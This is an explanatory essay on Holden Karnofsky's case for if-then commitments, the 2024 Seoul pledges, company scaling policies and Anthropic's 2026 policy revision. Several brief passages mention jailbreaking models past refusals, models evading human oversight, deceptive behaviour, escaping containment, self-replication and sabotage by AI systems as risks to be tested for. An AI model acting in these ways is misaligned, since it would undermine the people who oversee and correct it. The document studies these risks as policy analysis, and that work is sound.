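# Holden Karnofsky's "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" and the Seoul pledges

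## The Seoul pledges and the company policies that came before them

If-then commitments are promises by AI developers that if a model has dangerous capability X, protections Y will be in place. The developer agrees to delay its work if the protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher, made the case for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an essay that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published in September 2024. Four months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies had pledged to publish similar policies. Both the essay and the pledges built on work that had begun only in 2023.

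A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*, which the developer sets by training it on huge amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a thief who copies them escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous or is close to being able to. A quick evaluation is a set of exam questions in a subject such as biology. A slower but more informative one compares what novices achieve in a laboratory with and without the model's help. *Mitigations* are measures that lower a risk, such as monitoring users' requests or guarding the weights against theft.

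### Responsible scaling policies

The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it was consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, or RSPs ("scaling" is the field's word for building ever more capable systems). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, describes such a policy as a statement of how much capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and of the point past which it would have to stop until the protections improved.

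One of METR's examples was a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. It would have to secure the weights as well as it could if it was unable to protect them adequately, and build no more such models until its security was good enough. METR wanted each policy to state these limits and protections in advance, along with testing procedures, a plan for pausing and a way for outsiders to check that the company was following the policy.

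RSPs were attractive for political as much as technical reasons. People who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both agree to stop if tests found a dangerous capability and to carry on if they did not. This agreement depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building them. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. METR reworded its page a month after publication because readers feared it was offering RSPs in place of regulation.

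METR also saw a risk that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. A company that invoked the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky seems to have contributed more to the argument for the policies than to their design. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky writes in a note to the Carnegie Endowment essay that he worked with METR to define the policies and make a public case for them. Otherwise he worked mostly in private, encouraging companies to adopt them.

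Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI (2023) followed with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published the third, its Frontier Safety Framework, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledges (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

By then the British government had taken up the idea. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke about it before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the summit's programme included an item on "responsible capability scaling". The news site Transformer later listed the UK government as a pioneer of the concept, alongside METR, Christiano and Karnofsky.

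### The text of the pledges

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a short document, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the others as based in Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI), South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu.ai). On 7 February 2025 the UK government added the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025), which brought the total to twenty.

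Each signatory promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The four late signatories joined within days of that deadline. Several companies appear to have missed it, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents.

The document has eight numbered clauses. Those that bear most on if-then commitments are these:

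| Clause | What the company promises | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to monitor how close its models are to them | Where each threshold lies and how to measure it |
| III | To explain how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Which mitigations to use, and how strong they must be |
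| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to proceed only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold; in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | What the process is, and whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets | What to withhold |
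| VIII | To explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing its models and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part |

Clause IV is the if-then commitment itself. Its "if" comes from clause II and its "then" from clause III, and each signatory decides the content of both. Companies should set their thresholds with advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't specify who would do this. In clause I, companies promise without qualification to assess risks before deploying a model, but to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate".

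In Karnofsky's formula a capability triggers the commitment, while at Seoul the trigger was risk. Companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards already in place or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore both keep the pledge but reach different conclusions about models that could each guide a novice towards a biological weapon. If the first has set its threshold at that capability, its model has crossed the threshold, and the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. If the second has set its threshold at an estimated level of harm with safeguards in place, it may conclude that its model never came near the threshold.

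The Seoul commitments are explicitly voluntary, and they provide for no inspector and no penalty, even for a company that publishes nothing. They cover only models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind its rivals could argue that they do not yet apply to it. In place of METR's escape clause for companies with reckless competitors, they have a looser provision under which signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as the signatories publicly announce the changes and give their reasons.

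### Reception, and the governments' own promise

Many of the reactions come from a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, so they are favorable. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw the pledges as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted interoperable thresholds, which the signatories had not promised.

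The trade press was less enthusiastic. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out the exceptions in the transparency clause and cited a Politico report from the previous month. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but according to the report, three had not yet provided access. The sample is small but relevant, because that promise was also voluntary and came from the previous summit. The magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

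On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a similar promise in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is part of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The capabilities they had in mind were meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight.

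In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan explained that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe. If the countries had finished that work, it would have partly fixed the weakness of clause II, because outsiders could have compared every company's thresholds with a common set. But the ministers called their plan an "ambition". China took part in the day's discussions but did not sign the statement.

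### Where the term comes from

The Seoul document does not use the phrase "if-then commitments", and Karnofsky did not coin it. In his essay's acknowledgements, he credits it to an earlier paper, which he links to but does not name. That paper is very probably *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in October 2023 and was published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the pledges. It calls on major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures they will take if they find specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems.

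Bengio and his 24 co-authors saw company commitments as a way to "bridge the time" until regulation was complete. They mainly wanted regulation with the same conditional structure, in which strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. They thought governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. The best company commitments would inform standards for everyone. Bengio and colleagues also asked for independent scrutiny of the commitments, while the Seoul signatories promised only to explain whether and how outsiders were involved.

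Only a small group of people was involved with the idea. Bengio and two of his co-authors, Gillian Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang, praised the pledges in the British press release. Another co-author, Anca Dragan, had since joined Google DeepMind and helped introduce its framework.

### Karnofsky's roles and interests

Karnofsky belonged to that circle too, and had closer ties to the companies than most. He co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. In 2023 he disclosed "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse".

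On 29 April 2024, Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he was no longer much involved in making grants and wanted to end any confusion about his say in funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. At Carnegie, he planned to continue looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities and getting developers to commit in advance to adequate protections or a pause.

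A reader objected that the conflict of interest was more alarming in someone who influenced national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied on 13 May, eight days before the Seoul announcement, that his conflict of interest was significant and was not going away. His wife had no immediate plan to give up all her shares, which carried important voting rights, and even if she did, he could not claim impartiality as her husband. He noted that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. That is debatable, because Anthropic had written the first policy of this kind, and similar rules might burden it less than its competitors.

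Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, a month before the Paris deadline. The company had not announced the hire when *Fortune* reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). A spokesperson confirmed that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety planning for highly advanced AI, and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

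## Karnofsky's 2024 case for if-then commitments

The Carnegie Endowment published Karnofsky's essay on 13 September 2024, while he was still a visiting scholar there. He wrote it as a primer for people new to if-then commitments. He thought that AI might soon pose catastrophic risks, although the best models at the time did not, and that governments and companies wanted to prepare without needlessly slowing useful technology.

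The Seoul pledges play only a small part in Karnofsky's argument. He mentions them in one sentence of the introduction, as a sign of wide interest, and quotes three of their clauses in a note. In another note, he points out that Meta, Mistral and xAI, all known for releasing model weights to the public, had signed. He considers the Seoul approach much like his own and doesn't discuss the difference between a trigger based on risk and one based on capability.

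### The worked example

Most of the essay is about the danger of an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and adds that others might put the number lower. If a model could advise as well as an expert, everyone with access to it would have expert help. He concedes that controls on key materials might keep the weapons out of reach anyway.

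Technical problems make this danger hard to contain. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" them by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets around the refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusals altogether. Developers could instead try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but they might miss some of it, and the model might become worse at ordinary biology.

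Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a *tripwire*. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if its coaching can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes suggest a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a chance of, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves the threshold for "catastrophically damaging" open but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

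These numbers make the tripwire much easier to test for than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. If a hundred such people each had a 5 percent chance of success, the model would be below the tripwire, but about five of them would still succeed.

Once a model has the capability, its developer must meet two conditions:

- It may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get the advice.
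- It may store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even store it. This is stricter than METR's example from a year earlier, which let a developer with inadequate security keep the weights it already had. Karnofsky's version seems to require deleting them. To avoid that position, a developer would probably have to pause its work at the first signs that a model was approaching the tripwire.

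Companies also need a way to tell whether their protections are good enough. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests *red teaming*, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to extract the dangerous behavior and approves the safeguards only if it can't. Security is harder to judge because a single weakness can defeat the other protections. He starts with guidelines from RAND, a research organization, on the protection that model weights need against different kinds of attackers.

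### How the company frameworks compared

In the Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky compares his example with the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that all three companies have since replaced those versions, so his comparison does not cover their current policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the closest match. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. A model rated high if it gave meaningful help in creating a weapon to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Karnofsky's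 imagined attacker starts with slightly less knowledge. Nine months before Karnofsky used the word "tripwires", OpenAI had used it to explain how it chose its categories.

Anthropic's policy had "AI safety levels", or ASLs, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels. The protections at ASL-3 resembled those in the example. They included strong measures against misuse, and enough security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic also committed to pausing if its protections fell behind. It would apply ASL-3 to any model that "substantially" increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, a condition Karnofsky found less specific than his own tripwire.

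Karnofsky found a larger gap in Google's policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined a set of dangerous capabilities, such as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and set out five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards. It did not match the safeguards to the capabilities, so the company would work out a response only after a model had set off its tests. Google could also add procedures, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing.

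Google filled part of this gap within months. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced a recommended security level for each dangerous capability. But Google may still wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific mitigations, under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

### The benefits he expected

The first benefit was the political compromise METR had also hoped for. Karnofsky added that people who thought the dangerous capability was decades away would expect the commitments to require little more than some tests.

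A commitment would also give test designers a definite question to answer, namely whether a model is close to the tripwire. It would also help companies plan, because a company that expects a model to cross the tripwire in a certain number of years knows how long it has to build safeguards against jailbreaks and security against theft. As evidence, Karnofsky cited companies' own statements. Anthropic, for example, had reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers that needed strong protections to release their best models would compete to build those protections.

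The remaining benefit was a trial run for regulation, in which companies could try different tests and protections, learn which were practical and pass the lessons on to governments. METR had also said that regulators could hire the people who had done this work, and that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

### Testing for the tripwire

Karnofsky describes four kinds of test, from the most informative to the most practical.

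In the ideal experiment, determined people with no relevant expertise would try to make and release an actual weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it. Nobody could run this experiment, because it would involve releasing weapons.

A safer version replaces the weapon with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, such as work with a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. Tests like this are expensive and slow, and in 2024 they were not the main approach.

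Testers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI. Novices would do the laboratory work while exchanging messages with the expert, and a control group would work alone. This would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it wouldn't measure any particular model's abilities. Testers could then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. If novices fail even with a real expert's help, the danger is probably smaller than Karnofsky feared.

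The simplest tests, and the most common at the time, are sets of biology or chemistry questions that are deliberately easier than the tripwire. A model that does poorly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well may or may not be, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

Even a poor score can understate a model's abilities, since the model might do better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models, in which the most capable one, Opus, did worse than an older model on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers might have missed some of Opus's abilities. A score can also overstate a model's abilities, because the model may have memorized similar questions during training.

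For these reasons a commitment needs a safety buffer, so that the protections become due when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. According to the essay's notes, Anthropic planned to test its models each time their *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that just missed the test's threshold could have four times as much effective compute by the next test, which is still only two-thirds of the amount at which Anthropic expected the danger to begin. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training.

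The calculation fails if a capability appears suddenly, or if a new technique greatly improves a model after training. A larger buffer would help, but it would also impose costly protections on more models that turned out to be harmless.

### Open models

Some developers release "open" models, whose weights are public. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so it could not meet the first condition in Karnofsky's example with 2024 technology. He therefore saw a case for a rule that no developer may openly release a model that has crossed the tripwire.

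He did not fully endorse that rule, because he thought open models had especially large benefits. Open models let many people experiment and let researchers study AI without depending on the companies they might want to criticize. Some risks might justify expensive security for a closed model without justifying the loss of those benefits. He hoped that if-then commitments would move the debate from whether open models are good or bad to where the tripwires should be. He thought this was realistic, noting that Meta representatives had spoken of working on "no-go lines" for releases.

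### The limits he conceded

Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in the idea. Companies had published the first such policies less than a year earlier, and he thought many of their tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping". He warned that if AI became extremely dangerous within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be ready to contain it.

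He also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper over time and available to more developers. His answer was regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves, and probably international coordination.

Karnofsky accepted that no test could completely rule out a tripwire capability. He wrote that people who think the risks are huge and imminent would probably never find the framework cautious enough, while some others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance. The commitments also work better for sudden catastrophes than for harms that build up through many small incidents. Developers may prepare for the wrong dangers, though he thought some protections, especially security for weights, would be useful against many different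 dangers.

The hardest problem was that careful developers might keep their commitments while reckless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky replied that almost every way of reducing AI risk has this problem, and that poor security also creates it, because a reckless group could steal a careful company's model and run it without precautions. He also suggested an *escape clause*. The short version in his Carnegie Endowment essay allows a company to stop keeping its commitments if someone who isn't keeping them is close to building more capable models.

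METR's version, which he quotes in a note, is much stricter. The company must exhaust its other options, admit that its own work is no longer safe, seek the US government's input, and work with the authorities on limits that would bind every developer. Under Karnofsky's short form, a company could drop its commitments simply because a less careful rival was about to overtake it, without admitting anything. He hoped the question was not urgent, because the developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

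### The path to regulation

Karnofsky gave an example of how voluntary promises might become law. He stated the times relative to the essay's publication, and the dates in brackets are calculated from that.

- **Over the next one to two years (to between September 2025 and September 2026):** more companies publish commitments, and perhaps governments and civil society groups do too. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, advise on where the tripwires should be and what protections they require. Companies that already have commitments put them into practice and improve them.
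- **Starting in one to two years (from between September 2025 and September 2026):** the emphasis shifts to formal industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and to outside audits of whether companies are keeping their promises.
- **Perhaps as soon as two years or so (around September 2026):** if the practices are mature enough for formal standards, policymakers can base regulations on those that have proved practical.

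The last stage was the least certain because it depended on how quickly the practices matured. OpenAI and Anthropic had already written about keeping their boards informed and using outside auditors, but Karnofsky thought long-term success would probably require a profession of qualified auditors and legally enforceable commitments.

He suggested what each group could do in the meantime. Companies could adopt commitments and keep revising them. Safety institutes could publish non-binding guidance more ambitious than what companies had volunteered, so that the public could compare the companies' choices with it. Experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity could propose tripwires and tests. Policymakers could question companies in hearings and letters and give them incentives to write commitments, but he thought it was probably too early to require any particular commitment.

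### The December 2024 papers

Karnofsky published two follow-ups that December, both disclosing his family and financial ties to AI companies. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published on 10 December, Karnofsky (2024) considered where the tripwires should be. Companies had proposed most of the existing tripwires and had barely explained how they chose them.

Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, had a plausible route to harm, and could be tested for by developers. Protections against them also had to be difficult to implement, because a company can adopt an easy one right away. The potential damage had to be very high, with either a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. Six candidates at least plausibly met his criteria.

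| Candidate tripwire | A demanding test | Karnofsky's view of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Plausibly trillions of dollars |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons work to the level of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts | Possibly worse than a natural pandemic |
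| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts attack organizations that have agreed to take part | Hard to estimate, and a weaker case than some of the others |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws | Researchers see how many more flaws they find with the model | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year, but also a weaker case |
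| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Persuasion experts compare AI with traditional campaigns in randomized trials | Hard to quantify, with elections at stake |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress | Speculative but potentially extreme |

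The last candidate could lead to the others. The top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and Karnofsky thought a model able to replace those researchers could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Other dangerous capabilities might then arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

Karnofsky calls the demanding tests in the table *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could, in principle, run and use within about a year. They address the main weakness of simple question sets, which stop being reassuring once models do well on them. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer would have no practical way left to show that. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability and act accordingly.

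Karnofsky's damage estimates were rough. He and his collaborators had based them on informal calculations and conversations with companies, safety institutes and other experts, and had not yet turned any of the underlying work into an in-depth public report. He offered the list to provoke discussion and expected further analysis to change it.

Six days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing such unfinished work. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can demand trials, but nobody could study AI systems that did not yet exist. Risk management of that quality might take decades to develop for AI. Karnofsky thought halting AI development for that long was unrealistic and leaving it unrestricted was unwise. He argued that companies should instead treat their commitments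 as a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a basic first version that a company releases early and then improves.

He therefore asked critics to focus less on the commitments' lack of rigor and more on how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the questions left open. By that standard the companies were not doing especially well, since, as he acknowledged, there had been few public updates. Anthropic was an exception, having made many changes to give itself more flexibility. Its example shows a difficulty with his analogy, because customers usually notice when a new version of a product is worse, while a company can loosen a safety commitment and describe the change as a lesson from experience.

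Governments cannot revise laws as easily as companies revise policies, because each change means a new political fight. Karnofsky suggested three ways around this. Lawmakers could require companies to publish risk management practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. They could set up expert agencies with limited powers and expand or reduce those powers later. Or they could set broad rules for lawsuits over AI harms and let courts judge each case.

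## The critics and Karnofsky's own revision in 2026

One of the most detailed criticisms of conditional commitments came in late 2023, almost a year before Karnofsky's essay, when a specialist in AI standards argued that responsible scaling policies were risk management done wrong. In an industry such as nuclear power, risk management starts by deciding how much harm is tolerable and how likely it can be allowed to be. US regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers then look systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is and add protections until the risk is below the limit.

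Responsible scaling policies started with a capability instead, and didn't state what probability of catastrophe the company would accept. One threshold depended on whether most people with a life sciences degree could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The critic asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could. Karnofsky's tripwire later left much the same question open.

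The critic also attacked METR's escape clause, calling it the "white knight clause". The critic argued that every AI company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, so every company could find a reason to invoke the clause.

Karnofsky partly answered the first complaint in December 2024, when he argued that nobody could make risk estimates like those for nuclear reactors for AI systems that did not yet exist. The critic had anticipated this defense, pointing out that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from and got better at estimating rare failures by practicing. But those engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model. When the critic asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers about models at Anthropic's ASL-3 level, their estimates of the yearly chance of human extinction ran as high as 5 percent. Nobody can check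 these estimates, though publishing them would at least show what a company believes. The complaint about the escape clause was harder to answer, and it became more pressing in 2026.

### Stopping too late

Others feared that companies would keep developing AI until the danger was plain and then be unable to stop. The 2024 post *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* recommended an international treaty based on if-then commitments. A reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The safety buffer in Karnofsky's essay addresses this, but only if tests can detect that a dangerous capability is approaching.

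As a remedy, Michael Dickens asks in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* what commitments people might have written in 2020. He suggests triggers such as deceptive behavior, an escape from containment in a toy example, and some ability to act as an agent. He argues that AI models have done all of these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on mitigations and the companies have put them in place. He adds that a model only has to look potentially dangerous to justify a pause, even if some people doubt that it has crossed a line.

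Dickens is right that people get used to each new capability and forget that it would once have alarmed them. But nobody made the 2020 commitments he imagines. Someone choosing triggers in hindsight can pick ones that models have already met, and an opponent of a pause could just as easily pick ones they have not met. His triggers are also much broader than Karnofsky's tripwires. For example, "some degree of agentic capabilities" covers a harmless office assistant. His pause also has no definite end, because it lasts until researchers agree.

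A fairer test would use promises that companies actually made. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed this trigger to a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had decided that the capability, at the level first considered, did not require ASL-3. That may have been a sensible correction or the kind of drift that worries Dickens, but outsiders could at least compare the two versions.

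In 2023, Karnofsky had answered supporters of an immediate pause. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built powerful AI soon and on the current path, and he would have liked a global pause. But he feared that campaigning for one would produce a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that left chip production and research on algorithms untouched. AI might then advance extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a conditional pause could win over people who expected developers to manage the risks, or who cared most about keeping the United States ahead. Once they accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could add more conditions.

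That broad agreement did not lead to laws requiring a pause. In 2026 Karnofsky acknowledged that there was much less political will than he had hoped for, but thought the campaign for an immediate pause had fared even worse. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought governments had shown more interest in direct limits on AI than in conditional ones, though both men were relying only on impressions.

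### Acting too early

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the opposite objection. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* quotes him comparing the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The comparison fits if-then commitments well, though he was not talking about them in particular. An engineer in 1920 could hardly have written useful safety rules for an engine that nobody had built.

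The same post replies that technology can advance suddenly, and that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might leave only months to prepare. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave a different answer in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* He said that developers need to pause only if they have evidence that a model is dangerous, so they should test their models. The publication Transformer made a similar point about regulation in November 2024, presenting if-then commitments as a way to prepare for future risks while basing policy on evidence.

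These replies address the burden of acting early, since a developer whose models never become dangerous has to do little more than run tests, but not the chance that early rules will be badly designed. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a real problem. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who conceded that precise if-then commitments had not worked all that well and that setting sensible thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard. Thomas considered this partly a success, because companies had discovered the problem before governments wrote the thresholds into law.

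### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led the work and took significant responsibility for the change. He had begun pushing for it in February 2025, a month after joining the company and five months after the Carnegie essay.

Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

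| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for much better-resourced attackers |
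| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' capabilities and behavior, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test models for bad behavior | Make a strong argument that covers attacks by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

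The biggest loss was Anthropic's promise to pause if protections were not ready. Williams and Freund identify several others in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for GovAI. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became only a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and its promise to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. It did not weaken any of the protections already in place.

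Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Delay would hurt Anthropic least in these situations. Karnofsky expected this part of the policy to have little effect, good or bad, because a company can rarely be sure what its competitors are doing.

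The new *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after mitigations and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. These requirements are closer to the risk management that the 2023 critic wanted, although Anthropic still sets no numerical limit on risk.

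Outside review is required only when a report covers one of the most capable models and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Karnofsky said the company wanted to begin regular reviews sooner but had little experience with them and trouble finding reviewers without conflicts of interest. In April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's changelog.

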